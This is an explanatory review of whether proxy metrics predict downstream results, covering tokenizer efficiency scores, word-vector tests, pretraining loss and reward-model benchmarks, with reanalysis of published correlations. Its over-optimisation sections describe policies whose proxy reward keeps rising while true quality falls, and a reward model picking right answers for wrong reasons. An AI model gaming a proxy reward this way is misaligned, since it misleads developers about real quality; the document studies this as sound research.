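A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The most common way to build the vocabulary, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens until the vocabulary is full. Rare tokens give a model few examples to learn from, and extremely common ones, such as single letters, often have little meaning alone. *Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel* (Zouhar, Meister and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed scoring a tokenizer by how evenly it uses its vocabulary.

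Let p(t) be token t's share of all the tokens in a text, and |V| the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Rényi efficiency is

Eff = H / log₂|V|, where H = log₂(Σ p(t)^α) / (1 − α)

H is the Rényi entropy. The parameter α sets how much weight the most frequent tokens get, and at α = 1, H becomes the Shannon entropy. Efficiency reaches its maximum of 1 when all tokens are equally common.

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and α is 3. The cubes of the shares add up to 0.1, so H is log₂(0.1)/(−2), or 1.66. Dividing by log₂ 4 = 2 gives an efficiency of 0.83. The calculation needs only a tokenized text, so it takes seconds.

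### The original claim

Zouhar and colleagues built BPE tokenizers with vocabularies of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. For each size, they made several versions with different amounts of randomness in the choice of which pairs to merge, so some versions compressed text much worse than others. They trained models to translate between English and German with each tokenizer and averaged BLEU scores over five training runs. This and a second experiment took 495 translation models and about 800 GPU-days.

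A grid search on half of the data gave an α of about 2.5. With that setting, Rényi efficiency had a correlation of 0.78 with BLEU, compared with only −0.32 for a simpler metric, the average length of the tokenized text.

The paper's p-values imply a sample of about 25 tokenizers, which gives the correlation of 0.78 a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.90 by Fisher's method. That correlation is respectable, and the interval rules out chance. But the tokenizers were all variants of one algorithm, some of them deliberately made worse, and the models translated only one pair of languages.

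The evidence that Rényi efficiency beats its closest rival, percentile frequency, is much weaker. Percentile frequency adds up the frequencies of tokens in the middle of the frequency ranking. Zouhar and colleagues tuned its two cut-off points on the same half of the data, where its correlation with BLEU was 0.81. In the main comparison its correlation was 0.76, which is 0.02 below that of Rényi efficiency. They describe Rényi efficiency as significantly better than all the other predictors, but with 25 tokenizers and a correlation of 0.96 between the two metrics, the Williams test gives a t of about 0.5 for this difference, which is far from significant.

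Which of the two metrics is better also depends on how quality is measured. In a smaller experiment with 20 tokenizers and two language pairs, Zouhar and colleagues measured translation quality in four ways. The table shows what share of the variance in quality each metric explained.

| Measure of quality | English–German: Rényi | English–German: percentile | Czech–English: Rényi | Czech–English: percentile |
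|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 53% | 9% | 32% | 25% |
| chrF | 33% | 21% | 35% | 63% |
| BLEURT | 12% | 47% | 17% | 86% |
| COMET | 19% | 33% | 39% | 55% |

Rényi efficiency correlates most strongly with BLEU for both language pairs, but not with BLEURT or COMET for either. BLEURT and COMET are learned metrics, which have generally tracked human ratings better than BLEU. The paper presents this experiment as a replication of its findings, but a reader who cares about human judgement could draw the opposite conclusion about which metric to use. The percentages are squared correlations, so they don't show whether a higher score went with better or worse translations.

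The second main experiment compared 45 tokenizers from five algorithms. Rényi efficiency predicted held-out BLEU scores better than the name of the algorithm did, and the two together predicted better than either alone. Zouhar and colleagues concluded that a good tokenizer has qualities that Rényi efficiency doesn't measure. They held out tokenizers at random, so the test doesn't show how well the metric would predict scores for an algorithm that was not in the fitting data.

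### Raising the metric and lowering quality

Cognetta, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Two Counterexamples to Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel*, set out to raise Rényi efficiency while making translations worse. Their simpler method duplicates common tokens. For example, the tokenizer gets several interchangeable copies of "the" and picks one at random each time the word occurs. This spreads the word's frequency over the copies and makes the token distribution more even.

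In the four-token example, replacing the most common token with two copies changes the shares to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Efficiency rises from 0.83 to 0.92, although the copies add nothing useful. Ten copies would lower it to 0.64, because the vocabulary would more than triple. In a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, a few hundred copies add relatively little to the denominator, so efficiency usually rises.

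The copies make the model's task harder. Suppose the model gives the correct next word a total probability of 0.6, split equally among five copies, and gives a wrong word 0.2. Each copy then has a probability of only 0.12, so picking the most probable token produces the wrong word.

Cognetta and colleagues tested this on German-to-English translation. These are the results for the vocabulary size that worked best without duplication.

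| Tokenizer | Rényi efficiency | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 0.444 | 33.94 |
| 100 tokens, 3 copies each | 0.560 | 32.27 |
| 100 tokens, 5 copies each | 0.612 | 31.60 |
| 500 tokens, 3 copies each | 0.552 | 32.43 |
| 500 tokens, 5 copies each | 0.598 | 30.57 |

The same happened at three other vocabulary sizes. Every duplicated tokenizer had a higher efficiency than the original and a BLEU score at least one point lower, and in one case the model failed to learn to translate at all. Duplication also raised percentile frequency and left text length unchanged, so a developer using either of those measures would have missed the problem too.

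The second method breaks a random selection of tokens back into smaller pieces. This usually raised efficiency and lowered BLEU, but the differences were smaller than with the first method, and there were exceptions. At one vocabulary size, a version with higher efficiency scored 33.68 BLEU, against 33.60 for the original. Text length and percentile frequency predicted BLEU better here, because both got worse when the tokenizer broke up common words.

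These experiments refute the claim that raising Rényi efficiency causes better translation, so maximising it is not a reliable way to tune a tokenizer. They leave open whether the metric can rank ordinary tokenizers, because no real vocabulary would contain five copies of "the". Cognetta and colleagues make this point and do not discourage people from using the metric. Results from their four unmodified tokenizers are mildly encouraging. Rényi efficiency put five of the six pairs in the right order, although the BLEU scores differed by at most 0.35 points.

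### Tests on ordinary tokenizers

Better evidence about Rényi efficiency on ordinary tokenizers came from researchers who wanted to use the metric. In *Lexically Grounded Subword Segmentation*, Libovický and Helcl (2024) developed tokenizers designed to split words into meaningful parts, such as "walk" and "ing". They trained translation models for 18 language pairs with eight tokenization methods at three vocabulary sizes, then checked whether Rényi efficiency predicted the results.

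The measure correlated negatively with translation quality in 16 of the 18 language pairs, and the average correlation was −0.31. For the original language pair, the correlation was −0.13 from German to English and −0.38 from English to German. If the −0.38 covers all 24 tokenizers, its 95% interval runs from −0.68 to 0.03 and does not overlap with the interval around the original correlation of 0.78.

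The models differed little in quality, which makes the correlations noisy. Noise alone would have produced about as many positive correlations as negative ones, but the 18 results are not independent because they involve the same methods and only a few languages. Many of the negative correlations may arise because half of the methods first split words with Morfessor, a program that looks for meaningful parts of words. This raised Rényi efficiency and, with the standard tokenization algorithms, lowered translation quality. That would produce a negative correlation even if efficiency ranked the tokenizers correctly within each half.

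Whatever the explanation, the metric would usually have misled developers deciding whether to use a program like Morfessor, which is the type of choice it was supposed to help with. On another task, labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, the correlation averaged 0.54 over seven languages, ranging from −0.30 for Czech to 0.95 for Hungarian. So the metric isn't useless, but a positive result for one task does not carry over to another.

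The broadest test appeared in October 2026. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) compared 29 tokenizer metrics, including Rényi efficiency, with the performance of 159 language models on 48 benchmarks in nine languages. The models came from three collections. One had 14 models with about a billion parameters each, and another had 45 smaller English models. Within each of these two collections, the models differed only in their tokenizers. Lopardo and colleagues trained the third collection themselves. It had 100 small models in five languages, and their tokenizers differed in algorithm and vocabulary size.

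Average performance varied by 4.5 percentage points among the 14 larger models depending on the tokenizer, but no metric consistently predicted performance. Across all tasks, languages and collections, the highest correlation was 0.27, for the number of tokens that begin with a space, which accounts for only 7% of the variance in scores. Almost every metric had a correlation above 0.5 with at least one task and below −0.5 with another. No pair of metrics explained more than 9% of the variance.

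The 0.27 is not directly comparable with the original 0.78, because it uses scores on single tasks, which are noisier than an average. Many of the smaller models also performed near chance on some tasks, and no tokenizer metric can predict the results of guessing. Lopardo and colleagues repeated the analysis without those tasks and reached the same conclusion. A remaining problem is that a larger vocabulary also makes a model larger. The 14 models in the first collection were meant to differ only in tokenizer, but their total size ranges from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters.

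Their own new metric shows how a single collection of models can mislead. It scores each token by how strongly its characters belong together and how unpredictable the text is on either side, and a high score was supposed to indicate a natural unit of language. In the first collection, the metric's rank correlation with average English performance was −0.85, stronger than for any earlier metric but in the wrong direction. With 13 tokenizers, the 95% interval runs from about −0.96 to −0.49. The relationship persisted after they adjusted for several other properties of the tokenizers. But in the collection they trained themselves, it was not significant in any language, and its sign varied.

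A team that had only the first collection could have reversed the metric's interpretation and published a correlation of 0.85. Lopardo and colleagues expect that tests on a few tasks, in one language or one family of models, will often give statistically significant results that do not generalise.

### A better record with another target

A second study from October 2026 reached a more favourable conclusion, and its lead author was one of the developers of Rényi efficiency. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers and evaluated them in 31 languages. Their main target was not performance on tasks but bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

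bits per byte = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each actual next token, and B is the length of the text in bytes. Lower values are better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the values comparable between models with different tokenizers.

They calculated nine metrics separately for each language and trained a simple classifier to predict which of two tokenizers would give the lower average. The classifier was right for 89% of pairs, but for only 73.5% when they gave it a single overall value of each metric instead of one per language. The metrics also predicted the order better than training smaller models with the same tokenizers did.

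The test left out one family of similar tokenizers at a time, which is stricter than a random split, but the classifier's training data usually included the other tokenizer in a test pair and its model's results. Training the classifier also requires dozens of trained models, and all the models in the main comparison had the same architecture and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The 89% therefore describes how well a developer could screen further candidates after a large set of experiments, not how well anyone could choose a tokenizer from a formula alone.

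Rényi efficiency alone was again inconsistent. Its correlation with bits per byte was −0.72 for Greek, where a more even distribution went with better predictions, but +0.17 for Tamil.

Part of the relationship comes from a confounder, the amount of training text. All models in the main comparison trained on the same number of tokens, so models whose tokenizers pack more text into each token trained on more text. When Meister and colleagues adjusted for this, about three-fifths of the significant correlations for single languages remained significant. Compression, long a popular metric, did worse, as its link with bits per byte was significant under only one of four versions of the adjustment.

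The two October studies are compatible, because a metric can predict how well a model predicts text without predicting how well it answers questions. Earlier experiments in *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) are consistent with this. Meister and colleagues found rank correlations of up to 0.80 in absolute value between metrics like Rényi efficiency and bits per byte, while task accuracy was associated with more specific properties, such as how a tokenizer splits numbers. The 0.80 is the largest of several correlations, so a new test would probably give a smaller one. They also found that most of their metrics were related to accuracy on a grammar test, but they caution that their conclusions concern language modelling, not ability on tasks.

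### Word vectors and bias measures

Researchers had seen similar failures before. In the 2010s, most language software represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from text. Researchers usually evaluated these vectors by checking whether words that people rate as similar had similar vectors. In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016) found that most of the ten such tests they examined were poor predictors of performance on three tasks that involve labelling the words in a sentence.

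They attributed this to many of the tests not separating similarity from relatedness. "Coffee" and "cup" are related, but they are not similar in the way that "cup" and "mug" are. A program that labels words needs information about which words play the same role in a sentence, so vectors that place "coffee" near "cup" can score well on the test without helping the program. Only SimLex-999, which was designed to measure similarity alone, predicted performance. One success out of ten could be luck, but the test's design is a plausible reason for it.

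Developers also measured social bias in word vectors, for example by checking whether the vectors for occupations were closer to male or female words. They took a lower score as a sign that software built on the vectors would be fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) tested this on hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They measured bias in finished English and Spanish systems that worked out whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech. No relationship between bias in the vectors and bias in the systems held across all tasks and languages.

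That result undermines the common shortcut of altering word vectors until their bias score falls, because a developer who does this can't be sure that the finished system treats people more equally. It is a weaker objection to measuring bias at all, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend doing in the application itself.

### Does pretraining loss predict performance on tasks?

During pretraining, developers track a model's loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token it tries to predict. Bits per byte is the same quantity on a different scale. Loss falls smoothly as models get larger and train on more text, so developers can forecast it from small training runs. It is much less certain that they can also forecast performance on tasks.

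In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data and found that downstream performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the others, it might jump suddenly, get worse as models improved, or show no clear pattern. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely.

The 39% refers to forecasting scores, which is harder than ranking models. A sudden jump in performance would spoil a forecast but not a ranking. Performance that gets worse or shows no pattern is a problem for both.

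*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the difficulty with a study of five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, tracks scale well. That relationship weakens as the accuracy calculation converts the log-likelihood to a probability, compares it with the probabilities of the wrong answers on offer, and counts the question as right or wrong.

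An invented question with two possible answers shows how this happens.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct answer | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Probability of wrong answer | 0.008 | 0.035 |
| Log-likelihood of correct answer | −4.6 | −3.5 |
| Correct answer's share of the two | 56% | 46% |
| Result | right | wrong |

The large model gives the correct answer three times the probability that the small one does, but it gets the question wrong because the wrong answer has also become more probable. Both probabilities are low because the model gives most of its probability to text outside the listed answers. Predicting accuracy requires knowing how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale, and the average loss over ordinary text contains little information about that.

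Model rankings differ between benchmarks partly because accuracy scores are noisy and partly because some models have had more practice with a benchmark's format or subject than others. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) removed much of this difference in practice by fine-tuning every model on the same training examples for a benchmark before testing it. They used 61 models and 24 benchmarks.

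Before fine-tuning, different benchmarks often ranked the models differently, and a model's loss was a poor predictor of its scores. After fine-tuning, the rankings agreed much better, and loss was again related to performance. Even the loss measured before fine-tuning predicted the scores afterwards. Loss therefore seems to indicate how well a model can do after it has learned the task, rather than how well it does before fine-tuning.

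The restored link applies only to performance after fine-tuning, but a company that plans to release a model without such training needs to know how it performs out of the box. Also, after fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for nearly all the differences in scores, and training compute may well explain much of that factor. The result is therefore weaker evidence about models trained with equal compute than a partial correlation controlling for compute would be.

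### Predicting from small training runs

Comparing models of equal size and training length removes compute as a confounder. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this in *DataDecide*, a collection of models built to study how developers can choose training data from small experiments. They trained models on 25 text corpora at a range of sizes up to one billion parameters, with three runs for each combination of corpus and size. They used a small model's performance as the metric to predict the performance of a large model trained on the same corpus.

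Ranking pretraining corpora by the results of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two corpora would produce the better one-billion-parameter model in about 80% of comparisons, equivalent to a Kendall correlation of about 0.6. None of the eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several model sizes gave better predictions for the same amount of compute.

The choice of score for the small models also mattered. Small models often perform near chance on hard benchmarks, so their accuracy is little help in comparing corpora. Scores based on the probability of the correct answer still showed differences. Using them, Magnusson and colleagues could predict more than 80% of comparisons on several benchmarks, including MMLU, with about 0.01% of the compute of the large models. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation, since these scores are calculated before the steps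 that lose much of the signal.

A study published in May 2026 used the DataDecide models to test an alternative to loss. The alternative had a mean rank correlation of 0.81 with the target, compared with 0.36 for loss. A proxy with a high average correlation can still fail on some tasks, so a developer who cares about one task needs the correlation for that task.

The DataDecide models also share one architecture and training recipe, and some of the 25 corpora are differently filtered versions of the same source, so the corpora amount to fewer than 25 independent cases. The models are well suited to testing whether developers can use a proxy to choose between training corpora for models of up to a billion parameters. Using the proxy to compare architectures, or to choose data for a much larger model, would require a new test.

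## How reward-model benchmarks have held up

After pretraining, developers use reward models to select a chat model's best answers or to train it to give better ones. Training with every candidate reward model is expensive, so they compare reward models on benchmarks of ranked answers. In claims that these benchmarks predict downstream quality, each data point is a reward model. The metric is its benchmark score, and the target is the quality of the outputs that result from using it.

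### One accuracy score, two uses

Each benchmark item contains a prompt, an answer that people or an automatic check have marked as better, and one or more worse answers. The reward model scores every answer, and its accuracy is the share of items in which the better answer gets the highest score. Developers usually train reward models on similar pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer, and rewards of 5 and 1 imply a 98% chance, but accuracy counts both cases the same.

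In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the N answers. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The size of the differences between rewards also matters here, because the algorithm learns little from answers with nearly equal rewards.

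Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if its reward variance is low. Reward variance is the average squared distance between the rewards of the policy's answers and their mean. Suppose a policy gives three answers with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the three answers correctly, and both use the full scale from 0 to 1 on other answers that this policy almost never gives. The variances are 0.107 and 0.000067, a ratio of about 1,600. The theorem sets a minimum on the training time needed for a given improvement. This minimum is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so it is about 12 times as long for the second reward model.

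The variance depends on which answers the policy tends to give, so a reward model can suit one policy and not another. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score cannot reflect this.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used scores from a separate reward model as the "true" reward, in place of human judgement. They trained five ordinary reward models and built an artificial sixth, which ranked all answers in the true order, giving it 100% accuracy, but shrank the differences between their rewards. The true reward rose more slowly with the artificial model than with less accurate ones. Across the six, the increase in true reward after one pass through the training prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers.

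With only six reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.83 runs from 0.07 to 0.98. The negative correlation for accuracy is also partly due to the artificial model, which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared. Their experiment shows that accuracy is not enough, but it does not show that variance is a better general-purpose metric. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy was inaccurate, and the large gains in its own reward did not lead to the largest gains in true reward.

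### Over-optimisation

Optimising for an imperfect reward can eventually make a policy worse, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model in place of people and optimising the policy against a proxy reward model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell.

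For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score rises to 1.36 at a distance of 2.7 and is back at its starting level at 7.4. A developer who watched only the proxy score would not notice the decline.

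Best-of-N sampling is a milder form of optimisation than reinforcement learning because it only selects from answers the original model wrote. Its KL divergence from that model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and only 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. The KL divergences of the two methods are not directly comparable, though, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. They also found that penalising KL divergence, a common safeguard, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

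Similar curves appear in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO results well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a new law that accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. It explained 97% to 99% of the variance in their experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. A close fit to such a curve is evidence of how results change with more optimisation, but it doesn't show that developers can use a benchmark score to choose a reward model.

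Whether accuracy can predict over-optimisation depends on the kind of errors a reward model makes. In the simplest case, its score is the true reward plus independent noise, with the reward and the noise both normally distributed. If ρ is the correlation between the score and the true reward, accuracy is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, and a share ρ² of any gain in the score is a gain in true reward. At 75% accuracy, ρ² is 0.5, so that share is half, however hard the policy is optimised. A developer would then need to know only the accuracy, and further optimisation would never make the policy worse.

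*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) compared this prediction with experiments and found clear exceptions. As N increased in best-of-N selection, the gold score hardly fell for some combinations of gold and proxy models but fell noticeably for others with similar accuracy. Independent noise cannot cause such a fall, so those proxies must have overrated particular kinds of answers.

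To test accuracy as a predictor, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from one base model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they divided the improvement from optimising for the proxy by the improvement from optimising for the gold model directly. Accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO.

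If the 90 combinations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.75 would be 0.64 to 0.83. But they come from only ten reward models, and with ten data points the intervals are 0.23 to 0.94 for best-of-N and 0.02 to 0.90 for PPO. The ten models differed mainly in the amount of label noise. Reward models from different developers differ in many other ways, so accuracy probably predicts their usefulness less well.

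In these experiments, the most predictive test items also differed between the two uses. For best-of-N, accuracy was most predictive when each pair contained a middling answer and a poor one. For PPO, it was most predictive when each pair contained one of the best answers and a middling one, probably because training moves the policy towards the top of the range. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results.

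### A test against human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used real human preferences as the target in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained nine copies of the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model. Users of Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting chatbots without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes. The chatbots' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. The original language model scored 1178, and four of the nine chatbots scored slightly lower.

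Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) tests reward models on earlier Arena votes and on questions with checkable answers. Accuracy on the human votes best predicted the chatbots' scores, with a headline correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chat models had almost no correlation with those scores. That makes sense, because during training a reward model has to compare answers from one policy, not rank different models.

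With nine reward models, the confidence interval around the correlation of 0.77 for overall accuracy runs from 0.22 to 0.95. Its p-value is about 0.015, but Frick and colleagues also examined more than 70 combinations of statistic and prompt type, and the result would not be significant after correcting for 70 tests. That correction is too severe for overall accuracy, which any researcher would have tried first. It is more appropriate for their finding that performance in a reward model's weakest categories is the best predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.80.

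The nine reward models come from six families, and the two from the Athene family produced the two best chatbots. Four of the people who developed PPE, including Frick, also worked on Athene. Leaving that family out matters. For average accuracy on the checkable questions, the published scores give a correlation of 0.60 over all nine reward models and 0.29 over the other seven. (These two figures are new calculations from the published tables.)

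Frick and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench, the first widely used reward-model benchmark, correlated negatively with the same target. But they had picked popular models that did well on RewardBench, which narrowed the range of its scores and put the benchmark at a disadvantage in the comparison.

Frick and colleagues trained the language model with DPO. Each reward model picked the best of 16 answers that the language model had already written, and another of the 16 served as the worse example. This is closer to best-of-N than to reinforcement learning, in which the reward model keeps scoring new answers as the language model changes. Frick and colleagues caution that results with PPO could differ.

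### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses, with PPO as the training method. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them.

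The reward-model result with the most evidence is for best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven established benchmarks. The average score of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. If the reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.82 to 0.91. Many are related, because the 113 include public models and others that the team trained from a handful of base models. But even if they gave only as much information as 15 independent models, the interval would be 0.65 to 0.96.

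The 0.87 correlation still depends on which language model generates the answers. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 answers were then correct that choosing between them mattered little, so they used a weaker model that gave a clearer signal. That is sensible for comparing reward models, but a developer with a strong language model should expect a weaker relationship. The 113 reward models also vary widely in quality, so the correlation is less informative about models of similar quality.

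The PPO experiments used 17 reward models and all started from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table gives the range of scores for each group.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy, strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
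| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine strong matched reward models differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The three Llama-based reward models have the highest benchmark and best-of-16 scores, yet they barely improved the policy in training. The one with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5.

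The correlation between benchmark score and training result therefore depends almost entirely on which reward models are included. These are new calculations from the scores Malik and colleagues list, not results they report.

| Reward models included | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.72 |
| Without the single weakest | 0.21 |
| Without the three trained on reversed labels | −0.72 |
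| Nine strong matched models only | −0.26 |

The interval for the correlation of −0.26 runs from −0.79 to 0.49, so it is not evidence that higher benchmark scores lead to worse policies. The policies are so similar that chance could easily decide their order. For the same nine reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is 0.71, but it falls to 0.35 without the lowest-scoring model. RewardBench 2 can help a developer avoid a very bad reward model, but these results don't suggest that it can identify which decent one is best for training.

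Malik and colleagues also list scores on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE, and these benchmarks do no better. Over the nine strong matched models, their correlations with the PPO results range from −0.44 to 0.12. The highest, 0.12, is for PPE's human votes and is far below the 0.77 that PPE's developers found. This is a limited test of the developers' claim, because it uses PPO instead of DPO and judges the trained models by benchmark scores instead of human votes. The interval around the 0.12, −0.59 to 0.73, also overlaps with the developers' interval.

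Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results of the Llama-based reward models to a mismatch in lineage. The mismatch is small, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a Llama base model and differ only in their later training. The drop of at least three points is large compared with the spread among matched models, and it persisted at different KL penalty strengths. But the evidence comes from three closely related reward models and one policy. Reward variance is a possible explanation, because it depends on the policy, but Malik and colleagues did not test it here.

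The training results also reflect the best checkpoint over a range of settings for each reward model. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) had warned in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that testing a reward model through training mixes its quality with the effects of choices such as the algorithm and the amount of computation. Choosing the best checkpoint can hide over-optimisation, since it lets a developer stop before the policy gets worse. Some of the levelling-off may therefore come from careful tuning.

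Malik and colleagues conclude, in line with their evidence, that a developer who wants a reward model for training should apply the top-scoring model's training recipe to a base model that matches the policy, rather than simply download the top-scoring model.

### Two proposed replacements from 2026

Newer benchmarks are designed to predict training results better. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their reasons before stating which answer is better. Two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse, although its reward kept rising. Reward models with almost the same benchmark accuracy can therefore differ in how useful they are for training.

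They examined the written reasons and found that RRM-32B often chose the right answer for a wrong reason, such as praising bullet points when the real difference was empathy. They therefore defined a fidelity score, the share of comparisons in which both the choice and the reason agree with a reference. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, the fidelity score correlated at 0.947 with the average performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy.

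These correlations cover seven reward models. Six are versions of Qwen3 in two sizes, and the seventh is RRM-32B, whose failure prompted the new score. Including RRM-32B tests the score partly on the case that inspired it. The correlations in the last two columns are again new calculations, from the published results for the other six models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, published | Fidelity, published | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
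|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score still leads on all three benchmarks, but by a much smaller margin. On HelpSteer3, the Williams test gives a one-sided p-value for its lead of about 0.03 with all seven reward models and about 0.3 with six. The three benchmarks do not independently confirm the lead, because the reward models and trained policies are the same in each.

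Lai and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment in which they trained Qwen3 reward models either for correct choices alone or for correct choices with sound reasons. Training for sound reasons as well raised the average score of the resulting policies from 57.6 to 59.7 with the smaller reward model and from 59.4 to 61.7 with the larger. Within each pair, the base model and training settings were the same, so neither can explain the difference. But there are only two pairs, both from one model family, and the reference reasons may have improved the reward models in ways that the fidelity score doesn't measure.

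The metric's developers also chose the target, an average over eight benchmarks. Most of the gains came from three tests of general conversation and instruction following, while scores in mathematics and science stayed level or fell. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote the reference reasons and checked whether each reward model's reasons agreed with them. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro as a reward model, it had the lowest rate of wrong reasons on all three benchmarks, which may partly reflect agreement with its own reference reasons. Human annotators checked 53 of its verdicts on whether reasons agreed, and mostly concurred. The paper includes no replication on another set of reward models.

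The evidence for *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is weaker. The benchmark tests whether reward models can recognise which of two good answers suits a particular user, and the paper describes accuracy on it as "a faithful predictor" of results in practice. Across six reward models from two families, the rank correlation between accuracy and those results was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, with intervals from about −0.7 to 0.9 for both. The benchmark ordered nine of the 15 pairs of models correctly for best-of-N and ten for PPO, where guessing would get seven or eight.

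The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy, InternLM2-1.8B, came second of the six in both uses. The paper gives more prominence to another statistic, NDCG, on which the benchmark scored 0.92 and 0.93 out of 1. NDCG gives most of its weight to the top of a ranking. With six models and Ma and colleagues' formula, any ranking that puts the right model first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. A random ranking has a one in six chance of putting the right model first.

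The claim that the benchmark predicts usefulness is based on six reward models. Ma and colleagues argue that the rankings are reliable because each model's accuracy is calculated from about 1,000 comparisons, but those comparisons don't increase the number of models.

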